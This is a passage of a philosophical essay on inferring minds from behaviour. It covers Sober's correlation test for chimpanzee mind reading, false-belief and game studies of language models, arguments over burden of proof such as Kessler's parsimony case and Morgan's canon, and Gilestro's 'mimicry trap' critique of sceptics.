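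Sober proposes a way to use data to decide between one mechanism and many rules when counting can't. The frequency with which one stimulus leads to one response is compatible with any number of steps in between, but looking at two responses can be more informative. When the stimuli stay the same, the two responses should still tend to occur together if a single internal state leads to both, and should be unrelated if separate rules produce them.

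Sober suggests giving chimpanzees the tunnel test and the door test one straight after the other. A mind reader can connect the two by thinking that using the clear tunnel or the noisy door will alert the competitor. A behaviour reader has one rule about lines of sight and another about noise, so its choice of tunnel should not help us predict its choice of door.

Suppose 100 chimpanzees take both tests, and 80 choose the opaque tunnel and 80 choose the silent door. If unrelated rules produced these choices, we would expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 chimpanzees to choose well on both tests. If instead 60 chimpanzees thought about what the competitor would notice and always chose well, while the other 40 guessed, 60 + 20 = 80 would still choose well on each test, but 60 + 10 = 70 would choose well on both.

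| Choices | Unrelated rules | One shared thought |
|---|---|---|
| opaque tunnel, silent door | 64 | 70 |
| opaque tunnel, noisy door | 16 | 10 |
| clear tunnel, silent door | 16 | 10 |
| clear tunnel, noisy door | 4 | 10 |

A correlation like this could also arise because a hungry or attentive chimpanzee might do better on both tests, whatever it was thinking about. To check, researchers could add an equally demanding test with no competitor. If success on it correlated only weakly with success on the other two, general alertness would be a poor explanation. The research on infants ruled out a general improvement in memory in much the same way.

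Some evidence of this kind already exists for humans. Call and Tomasello report that five-year-olds' results on a non-verbal false-belief test correlated with their results on the usual verbal one. Younger children also hide both visual and auditory information from others. Melis, Call and Tomasello (*36-month-olds conceal visual and auditory information from others*) found, for example, that three-year-olds were more likely to disobey an adult who could not see what they were doing.

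Other species may have one of the two abilities without the other. Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues, in *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, tested dogs that were trying to get forbidden food from a tunnel. *Gaze following*, a review, reports that orangutans showed no preference for an opaque tunnel when researchers repeated the test with them.

Chimpanzees also fail some tests of reading other minds. In one experiment, they did not avoid food that an experimenter had hidden noisily within a rival's hearing, even though they could use the noise to find food themselves. This doesn't rule out a general ability to read minds, since they may have understood hearing but failed to remember what the rival had heard. But the failure makes it risky to infer such an ability from a list of successes.

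### Andrews's criticism

Andrews objects that a behaviour reader could connect the two tests too. It might have a concept of detection, meaning that one thing responds to the presence of another, as litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee could notice that it got food when it hid behind a rock and when it suppressed its usual food call, and conclude that it should avoid detection. It would then have one reason to choose both the opaque tunnel and the silent door, so its choices would correlate just as a mind reader's would.

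This also removes an advantage that mind reading might have under AIC, because the behaviour reader no longer needs more separately learned rules than the mind reader. Sober accepts that his test cannot distinguish mind reading from behaviour reading that includes such a link.

The objection succeeds against the test as a way to detect whether chimpanzees think about minds. But a chimpanzee that avoids detection in general has one mechanism for both sight and sound, so a correlation would still count against a set of unrelated rules.

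In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed a test, which Povinelli and Vonk refined, to show whether such a mechanism involves an understanding of seeing. In the design Karg (2015) describes, an animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through only one pair. It then meets two people wearing the goggles. It has never watched anyone else wear them, so it has not learned how wearers behave. If it expects the person in the opaque goggles not to see, it seems to be drawing on its own experience of seeing.

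Andrews also objects that a chimpanzee in opaque goggles may learn only that it can't do things while wearing them. It could then steal from someone in the same goggles because it expects that person to be unable to do things either. Penn and Povinelli answer that to know begging from the wearer will fail, the chimpanzee must grasp that the goggles stop anyone who wears them from seeing what is going on. Andrews thinks one could describe this as a lack of information, without mentioning the mind.

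Penn and Povinelli also accept a less demanding standard, under which an animal uses a mental concept if it treats different-looking behaviours as one kind because the same cognitive state lies behind them. Andrews points out that if any such intermediate state is enough, there is already evidence for it, because chimpanzees passed a version of the goggles test in 2015 and ravens did in 2016. The title of a 2024 study, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*, suggests that dogs may differ.

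Andrews thinks that, in some cases, knowing how behaviours are connected is the same as knowing about minds. If so, mind reading is a different description of what the animal already knows, not an extra step that a parsimonious theorist can remove.

The earlier point about levels of description applies here. Both chimpanzees and people may fit the coarse description "tracks whether a rival will respond to me". Sober's correlations can support that description without supporting the finer one, "thinks that the rival sees me".

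### False beliefs in apes and language models

Seeing and hearing are relatively simple mental states to track. A false belief is harder because the observer has to keep the other's view of the world separate from the facts. In 2008 Call and Tomasello concluded that there was no experimental evidence that chimpanzees could do this. In one experiment, a dominant chimpanzee saw where food was but didn't see someone move it afterwards. A subordinate that understood this mistake would have known that the dominant would go to the wrong place, and should have chosen almost perfectly.

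Later evidence was more favourable. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, discusses a study in which great apes passed a test designed for infants. The test measures where the subject looks in anticipation of someone's action, so the subject doesn't have to choose or compete.

Researchers usually give language models the test as a story. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes one in which Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves it to a basket. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, "Sean comes back and goes to get the book from the...". The right completion is "box", because Sean doesn't know that the book has moved. If he had watched Anna move it, the right completion would be "basket".

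Trott and colleagues wrote 12 such stories in 16 versions each, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. The model gave the right place the higher probability 74.5 per cent of the time, while people got 82.7 per cent right. This gap depends on excluding many participants who failed attention checks. With them included, and counting only answers that named one of the two places, people got 73.1 per cent right.

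GPT-3's preferences also did not fully explain people's answers. Whether Sean had seen the move still helped to predict what people wrote after the researchers controlled for those preferences. They infer that learning from language may be only part of how people come to reason about beliefs.

GPT-3 also responded to a cruder cue, the wording of the last sentence. It leaned towards the book's original location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and towards its real location after "Sean goes to get the book from the", probably because people tend to mention what someone thinks when that person is wrong. A rule about the word "thinks" could produce some correct answers without tracking what Sean saw. It cannot explain all of them, because what Sean saw affected GPT-3's answers with both wordings.

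Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that later models often matched or outperformed people on such stories, but failed when researchers made simple changes to the stories.

### Playing against an opponent

In the second half of 2025, Sohail and colleagues tested 2,099 language-model agents in games where they had to outguess an opponent, and compared them with 251 people. In an inspection game of 150 rounds, the player was an employee who could work or shirk, and a computer program was the employer, who could inspect or not. The program adapted to what the player seemed to expect. Some of the models also played with a prompt that told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows average points per round.

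| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when told to predict first, did not differ significantly from people. All the others earned less.

Scores alone are again weak evidence about the mechanism. When told to predict, GPT-4.1 guessed the employer's choices better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Yet all three earned more than before, so better predictions cannot be the whole explanation. Groups that changed their choice more often from round to round also tended to earn more. Sohail and colleagues interpret this as strategic adaptation, but frequent switching could also help simply by making a player harder to exploit.

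They therefore compared three formulas for how players choose. In the first, the player learns only which choices have been rewarded. In the second, the player also estimates what the opponent tends to do, and in the third, the player allows for the effect of their own choices on the opponent. The third formula best fitted people's choices in the inspection game.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents reasoning at three different depths, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to match and outperformed people. This is good evidence that it behaves flexibly, but weaker evidence about the procedure it uses, because the researchers infer the depth of reasoning from its choices.

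### Whether unification supports one mechanism in a model

Tomasello and Call's argument relies on chimpanzees having had little chance to learn the rules that behaviour reading requires. A language model has had far more chance to learn them, because its training text contains stories about deceived characters, advice on bluffing and probably many descriptions of false-belief tests. A wide range of successes is therefore less surprising from a model that has only learned rules than it would be from a chimpanzee that had done the same.

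New stories don't solve the problem if they keep the old structure. Sean and his book were new to GPT-3, but the rule "someone who was out of the room will look where the object was at first" would still have given the right answer. That rule would fail in a test with a new structure, such as one where the box is made of glass and Sean can see it is empty. The games are less predictable, because the opponent reacts to each move, but people have also written a great deal about thinking one step ahead in rock-paper-scissors.

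Suppose a model with a general mechanism passes any test with probability 0.9, while a model with learned rules passes a familiar test with probability 0.8 and a test with a new structure with probability 0.3. If the results are independent once we know which kind of model it is, passing ten familiar tests multiplies the odds that the model has a general mechanism by (0.9/0.8)<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.2. Passing three tests with new structures multiplies those odds by (0.9/0.3)³ = 27.

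Sober's test also needs changing for language models. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same two tests many times, in separate conversations. The weights are fixed and only the random choice of words varies, so success on one test cannot make success on the other more likely, even if a single mechanism produces both answers. If both tests are in the same conversation, the model's first answer is part of the prompt for the second, which could correlate the results even if separate rules produce them.

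Changing the model's internal activity would be a better test. Researchers could find a pattern that tracks where a character believes an object is, then alter that pattern, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion vectors. If this changed the model's answers about misplaced books, lies and bluffs, but not about where the objects really were, that would favour one mechanism. If each kind of task depended on a different pattern, many learned rules would be the better explanation.

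For chimpanzees, the most useful results would be success on the first trial in new situations, as in the goggles test, and a correlation between hiding sights and hiding sounds that alertness could not explain. For people, researchers would want to know whether scores on verbal and non-verbal tests still correlate once they control for general ability.

Even if all these results came in and showed that people, chimpanzees and language models each have one general mechanism, these could still be three different mechanisms. Tomasello and Call argue for one mechanism within each chimpanzee, where a single state could cause both the choice of tunnel and the choice of door. Their argument gives no reason to expect the same kind of state in a child or in GPT-5.

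The mechanisms might also cover different things. A chimpanzee's might track only what a rival will detect, while a person might also use theirs to explain why someone acted, and a model's might track who knows what in a text. Comparing errors would help tell the mechanisms apart. One that represents Sean's false belief predicts that he will go to the box, while one that represents him only as ignorant doesn't predict where he will look.

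## Which hypothesis carries the burden of proof

When the evidence doesn't settle whether an animal or a language model has M, people often argue about who has the burden of proof, and both sides appeal to Occam's razor. Some think the simplest assumption is that animals and machines lack human-like minds, so anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. Others think that if something behaves as people do, the simplest assumption is that it has a mind too, so those who deny this have to prove their case.

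### Kessler's argument for consciousness

Kessler takes the second view in *The Parsimony Argument*, which appeared on Substack on 28 December 2025. The essay assumes that consciousness is physical and helps to cause what people think and do. Language models now show much of the behaviour that goes with it, such as planning, open-ended reasoning and long, coherent conversation. Kessler lists five possible explanations:

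- the model is conscious
- it has learned patterns from human text
- it simulates a persona when someone prompts it to
- people project a mind onto anything that writes fluently
- training has produced internal structure that resembles unified thought

Kessler argues that the first explanation needs the fewest new assumptions, because we already know from our own case that consciousness exists and causes such behaviour. Each of the others has to add a mechanism and assume that it neither produces nor uses consciousness. Kessler therefore places the burden of proof on those who say language models are not conscious.

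Kessler cites epileptic seizures that take away both awareness and coherent reasoning as evidence that consciousness affects behaviour. Kessler also cites blindsight, in which people respond to things they do not consciously see, but less well and less flexibly. This evidence that consciousness matters in people is reasonable but not conclusive. A seizure that disrupts large parts of the brain might remove awareness and reasoning separately, as a power cut stops both the fridge and the lights. These cases also do not show that a system with a very different design would need consciousness to reason.

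### What each side has to add

The claim about extra mechanisms is weaker. Learning from human text is also a known cause, since developers train language models on it. Someone who thinks a model is conscious has to accept this too, so the rival explanation adds no extra mechanism. Consciousness alone does not explain how a network chooses its next word, so Kessler's hypothesis also needs some further mechanism inside the model.

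The five explanations don't exclude one another either. Learning from text explains how a model acquired its behaviour, simulating a persona describes what the model does, and projection explains how people react to it. All of these could be true of a conscious model. Kessler partly recognises this, and points out that the internal structure might be what consciousness is. But Kessler also complains that we have no way to choose among the non-conscious theories, and if they are compatible, we may not need to choose.

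Let T be the claim that training on human text produced the behaviour, and C the claim that the model is conscious. There are then three positions:

- T
- T and C
- T and not C

The second and third hypotheses each add one claim to the first, so neither can be more probable than it. Someone who follows the razor of silence accepts only the first and makes no claim about consciousness. Kessler counts "not C" as an extra assumption but does not count C, arguing that consciousness is already familiar from humans. Although that makes C a familiar kind of claim, it is still a further claim about the model.

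Kessler could reply that C explains things that T does not. The essay suggests that consciousness predicts that language models will gain unexpected abilities as they grow and do worse in areas far from their training data. We would expect the second of almost anything that learns from examples. A spam filter, for instance, is worse at recognising kinds of message that weren't in its training data. The first is more interesting, but a larger network might gain unexpected abilities by developing more general procedures, whether or not it was conscious. If C and T predict these features equally well, the features don't favour either hypothesis.

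### The missing counterexample

Kessler accepts that the argument works only if no non-conscious system shows the same behaviour. Writing grammatical English is therefore not enough, because a basic chatbot can do it and Kessler assumes it is not conscious. For richer behaviour, Kessler says, humans were the only example before language models. The essay compares "consciousness causes the behaviour" to "copper conducts electricity", which we can extend from copper in Arizona to copper in California unless someone finds a piece that does not conduct.

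But anyone can use a battery and a bulb to test whether Californian copper conducts electricity, whereas we have no agreed test for consciousness in a language model. If language models were a counterexample, we would not be able to tell. Anyone who says there is no counterexample is therefore already assuming that language models are not one.

By Kessler's reasoning, the first chatbot should have counted as conscious, because until then only people had written grammatical English. We reject that conclusion because we know how such a simple program works. If knowing the mechanism can override the inference from behaviour in this case, a critic may also appeal to the mechanism of a language model.

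Neurons are also a known cause of planning and reasoning in humans. Before language models, nothing without neurons could hold a long conversation about philosophy, so by the same argument, the first machine to do so should have had neurons. Kessler needs a reason to think that consciousness must accompany the behaviour when neurons need not. In Kessler's comparison with flight, physics provides the reason, since a wing moving through air can produce lift whether it is made of feathers or aluminium.

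Kessler is still right that someone who denies that a model is conscious is also putting forward a hypothesis. Showing that Kessler's argument fails does not support that hypothesis. In *There are no slam dunks against LLM consciousness*, the blogger jackmastermind similarly argues that differences between people and models may turn out to matter a great deal, but that pointing to a difference is not enough to dismiss the possibility that models are conscious.

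*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) at least tries to meet this burden. It claims to prove that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory of consciousness could apply to a basic language model, and it holds that consciousness requires continual learning. Even if the proof works, concluding that such a model isn't conscious requires a further premise, that some falsifiable and non-trivial theory must be true of anything conscious. But unlike a default assumption, the paper gives readers an argument they can examine.

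### Morgan's canon

Morgan's canon instead places the burden on those who attribute an action to a higher mental faculty. Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that we may not attribute an action to "the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". His dog, for example, learned to open a gate after accidentally lifting the latch with its head. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches.

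Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that most people now read the canon as a rule of parsimony. Morgan himself thought that simplicity often favoured attributing reason to animals, because this can seem simpler than tracing their behaviour to a complicated history of practical experience. But he argued that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would explain the Grand Canyon more simply than a river wearing away rock for ages. He added that explaining an animal's behaviour by reason is simple only because it assumes the animal has a complex mind, and that this assumption needs its own evidence. Morgan could therefore accept premise 3 of the shared-mechanism inference and still reject premise 4.

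Morgan defended the canon by appealing to evolution. He expected each species to have developed the faculties that were useful in its own conditions of life, so a dog might surpass humans in one faculty, have less of another and lack a third. We therefore cannot treat its mind as a smaller version of ours. Morgan later clarified that the canon lets us explain behaviour by higher processes when we have independent evidence that the animal has them.

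Morgan also imagined a chronometer that could think and wanted to understand other timepieces. If it could not open them, it would probably assume they all had a mainspring like its own. If it could, it would find some built much like itself and infer that their minds were similar. But when it found weights and a pendulum inside a kitchen clock, it would decline to give an opinion about the clock's mind. Morgan treated other vertebrates like the similar timepieces, because their brains resemble ours, and insects like the kitchen clock. A language model is built even less like us than an insect is, so Morgan's example suggests withholding judgement about whether it has a mind, rather than denying that it has one.

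### A defence of the canon and its critics

In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend an argument that philosophers have generally considered fatally flawed. They take it to rest on Morgan's beliefs that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

These beliefs might support the canon. If learning by trial and error explains everything a dog does, a dog that could also reason would still learn by trial and error, and reason would add nothing to its behaviour. Reason would then bring no advantage and, by Morgan's second belief, would not have evolved. This would be a reason to deny that dogs can reason, but it requires evidence about all of their behaviour. Even if a dog opened one gate by trial and error, reason might still be useful to it elsewhere.

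The argument is harder to apply to language models. A model can solve mathematical problems without the perception and movement that came first in animals, so we cannot assume that its higher abilities depend on the same lower ones. *Interpretations without justification* (Starzak, 2017) rejects the canon, arguing that it needs both a clear account of what makes one process "higher" than another and a reason to prefer the lower one. The first requirement is especially hard to meet for a language model. For example, it is unclear whether copying a phrase from the prompt is a lower process than recalling a fact from the weights.

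Critics also disagree with the canon's defenders about what it permits. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan’s Canon*, distinguishes four versions:

| Version | What it tells researchers to do |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive | never explain animal behaviour by mental states |
| Conservative | accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data |
| Restraining | do not accept the higher explanation while a lower one fits |
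| Cautionary | remember how often people have overestimated animals |

The conservative version is a razor of denial and the restraining version a razor of silence. Fitzpatrick finds Morgan using the canon in both ways, and rejects all four versions. He objects that the conservative version tells researchers to accept an explanation precisely when the data do not support it over its rival, although they could remain neutral. He uses the term "armchair denialism" for concluding that a lower explanation is true because it could be. His example is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued that simpler processes could explain the apparent evidence that some animals monitor their own thoughts, and concluded, at least provisionally, that these animals do not.

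A better defence of the canon relies on how common a process is. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that it makes sense to prefer explanations based on processes already known to be widespread among animals, such as conditioning. This is a claim about prior probability, like the doctor's reason for diagnosing a cold. Fitzpatrick replies that researchers still disagree about how much behaviour conditioning explains, but he accepts that background knowledge can sometimes favour a lower explanation. For example, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts.

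Halina also thinks the canon may be useful in particular contexts. If researchers know that a species can learn by association, it makes sense to rule out that explanation before inferring a more sophisticated ability. For a language model, the corresponding step would be to rule out processes that researchers have already found in similar models, such as comparing lengths by treating the numbers and the units separately.

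### Two errors and their costs

Any rule about the burden of proof makes one of two errors more likely than the other. People may attribute M to something that lacks it, or deny M to something that has it. Morgan's canon is meant to reduce false attributions, but Fitzpatrick points out that its conservative version makes false denials more likely. Kessler's rule has the opposite bias. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that comparative psychology benefits when researchers work from competing biased principles. That may be a good way to organise research, but it gives no one else a basis for deciding what to believe in the meantime.

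For someone who has to act, the cost of each error matters. Let p be the probability that an animal feels pain during a procedure, a the cost of giving it an anaesthetic it did not need, and d the cost of withholding one it did need. The expected cost of giving the anaesthetic is (1 − p) × a, and the expected cost of withholding it is p × d. Giving it is therefore better when

p > a/(a + d)

If withholding a necessary anaesthetic is nine times as bad as giving an unnecessary one, a vet should give it whenever the probability of pain is above 0.1. A vet who puts that probability at 0.2 should therefore give the anaesthetic, even while believing that the animal probably feels nothing.

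Morgan thought that a harsh view of a neighbour's motives could do the neighbour grave wrong, but that a harsh view of an animal's faculties would hardly have such practical consequences. Anyone who worries about how farms and laboratories treat animals will disagree. But if wrongly denying a mental state could do serious harm, that is a reason for precautions. It does not make it more probable that the animal, or a language model, has that state. Kessler's essay claims that consciousness is the best explanation. A precautionary argument would fit Kessler's concern with ethics, but it could not establish that claim.

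### "It just predicts text"

Some critics of language models think they can easily meet the burden of proof by arguing that a model just predicts the next piece of text, so it cannot reason or understand. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, accepts the premise but not the conclusion. Gilestro points out that the same argument would imply that brains cannot reason either, because they just pass on electrical and chemical signals.

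The comparison shows that the critics' argument is invalid, because a description of a system's basic operations doesn't rule out other descriptions of what it does. In Marr's terms, predicting text is a task, and the task alone doesn't determine the procedure. A person who guesses the last line of a detective story is predicting text, and may do it by working out who committed the murder.

Researchers can find out what procedures training has produced. Gilestro describes a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could still work out the positions of the pieces on the board from the network's internal activity. Another network learned modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock face. It developed a general method based on trigonometry instead of storing a table of answers.

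A model also can't look up everything it says, because it is too small to hold a full copy of its training text. Gilestro estimates that a Llama model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up 30 to 100 times as much. The model must therefore have compressed the text somehow. But Gilestro acknowledges that models memorise some passages, and that an ordinary file-compression program can shrink a text without understanding it.

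This evidence counts against the claim that language models only reproduce which words tend to occur together. It gives weaker support to the shared-mechanism inference, because a model could use many mechanisms that are neither a lookup table nor M. For example, the network that learned modular arithmetic used trigonometry, which few people use to work out what time it will be in five hours.

Critics who use the word "just" assume what they need to show, as does Kessler in assuming that nothing non-conscious behaves like a language model. Schwitzgebel and Pober's Mimicry Argument does not depend on the word, since it leaves open whether a model is conscious.

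### Charges of a double standard

Other writers think the problem is a bias against non-human minds. De Waal used the term "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that animals have human-like characteristics. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner added "anthropofabulation", the mistake of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. For example, someone might say that a chimpanzee merely uses a rule of thumb while people reason, although people often use rules of thumb too.

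Gilestro sees a double standard in a 2025 study of how people and language models judge the credibility of news sources. Six models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. But the study called the models' success an illusion of knowledge because they relied on associations between words, while it described the people as using different and less consistent indicators. Gilestro is right that the same question about method should apply to both. However, the models' training data may have included a great deal about the reputation of these sources, so their high scores could reflect that information more than good judgement.

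Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, look more closely at how such a bias affects experiments. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. Researchers often warn that a model may pass a test without having the ability it tests. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers too rarely consider that a model may have the ability but fail for an unrelated reason.

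In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, so at least part of the original difference came from the test conditions.

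Such explanations can also become too convenient. Language models do well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but do worse when the puzzle reorders the alphabet. Some researchers conclude that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Others reply that the new puzzles require counting, which models do poorly at for separate reasons. Researchers can test this reply by giving models a tool that counts for them. If counting is the obstacle, the models should then succeed. If they still failed and their defenders proposed another obstacle, Guest and Martin's complaint about researchers who explain away failures would apply.

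Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it does not solve a problem as people do. They give the example of a model that has learned a general procedure for addition different from the human one. This model can add, because its procedure works on new numbers, whereas a model that relies on a list of memorised sums cannot.

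The chauvinist holds that anything without the human mechanism lacks real competence, which is logically equivalent to saying that anything with real competence has the human mechanism. The defender of the shared-mechanism inference can accept the same premise. The defender sees the model succeed and infers that it has the human mechanism, whereas the chauvinist starts from the observation that it lacks this mechanism and infers that its success is not real competence. If Millière and Rathkopf are right that different procedures can produce the same competence, both inferences fail.

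Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a good place to start looking but should not be a requirement. This is their reply to the objection that human thought is the only fair standard for a machine that learned from human text. On how to correct for bias, they quote Sober's remark about comparative psychology that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

### The mimicry trap

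Gilestro argues that all these biases share a form, the "mimicry trap". Someone is committed to the view that a certain kind of entity cannot have an ability. When the entity does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the person calls it imitation to keep the original view. Gilestro accepts that calling something imitation can be reasonable, but it becomes a trap when no evidence could change the person's mind.

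Someone in the trap has given the ability a prior probability of zero. Evidence works by multiplying the odds, so no amount of it can raise that probability. Gilestro proposes that sceptics say in advance what measurable result would persuade them, and that it be one that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal.

Gilestro also turns Occam's razor against the sceptics. To call a system a mimic, on this view, is to say that it lacks some further property that would make its intelligence genuine. Call this property E. If E has no effect on anything we could observe, then

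Pr(evidence | E) = Pr(evidence | no E)

and no evidence could ever tell us whether E is missing. Gilestro concludes that E does no work except to protect the sceptic's verdict, so we should stop positing it.

This is a good objection to an appeal to "real" understanding that nobody can define, but it doesn't work against every claim that a system is a mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic may have the property its features suggest, and they say what kind of training would change their assessment. A claim that a model lacks M also need not refer to anything hidden. A model that compares lengths by rules of thumb instead of magnitudes will make different errors, and researchers have looked for those errors.

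The equation also implies that the evidence can't support the claim that E is present either. Kessler therefore could not use Gilestro's argument to defend consciousness in language models, and Gilestro does not offer it for that purpose. *The Mimicry Trap* defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and leaves consciousness open. Gilestro's view that blanket denial now needs positive evidence is reasonable for intelligence in this sense, because much of the definition concerns behaviour.

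### When verdicts may differ

Applying the same standard to animals and language models can lead to different conclusions about them. Suppose a dog yelps when someone steps on its paw, a parrot that has often heard people say "that hurts" repeats it, and a language model writes the same words in a conversation. The table shows the same calculation for each case, using invented probabilities.

| Case | Pr(pain) before | Pr(behaviour if in pain) | Pr(behaviour if not) | Pr(pain) after |
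|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog yelps | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| parrot says "that hurts" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| model writes "that hurts" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The words are not evidence of pain in either the parrot or the model, because each would be as likely to produce them without being in pain. So the calculation is not biased in favour of animals. The parrot's probability of being in pain ends up higher because it started higher, given that the parrot shares ancestors with us and has a nervous system that reacts to injury.

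The figure of 0.10 for the model also needs a defence. The lack of a common ancestor removes one reason to think that a model feels pain, but it isn't evidence that the model feels none. A sceptic might argue that pain evolved to protect a body, and that a language model has no body to protect. Someone unconvinced by this could start from a higher figure and would end at that same figure, since the words make no difference in either case.

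Behaviour that goes beyond copying is better evidence, for animals and models alike. Gilestro describes bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one further away. Copying alone would not explain this choice. A model deserves the same credit if it solves a problem in a way that its training text doesn't explain, though this is much harder to establish because there is so much text.

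Judging two cases differently is prejudice when the evidence for both is the same. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. In 1772 eighteen prominent men examined her to decide whether she could have written it, a test that white poets did not routinely face. They confirmed that she had, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. People also held her education against her, although white poets had learned from books and teachers too. Nothing about how Wheatley came to write justified doubting her more than other poets. Gilestro treats the case as a clear example of the trap, comparing only the form of the reasoning and not the wrongs involved.

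Language models learn to write differently from people, so taking a model's history into account isn't prejudice in itself. Gilestro tests this with a thought experiment in which the same model arrives on a probe from another planet and nobody knows who built it or how. Gilestro suspects that many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than they do now. They may be right to change their estimate if they know less about its history, because copying would no longer be an established explanation of its behaviour. But if the model wrote fluent English from the start, the first thing to check would be whether it had learned from human writing.
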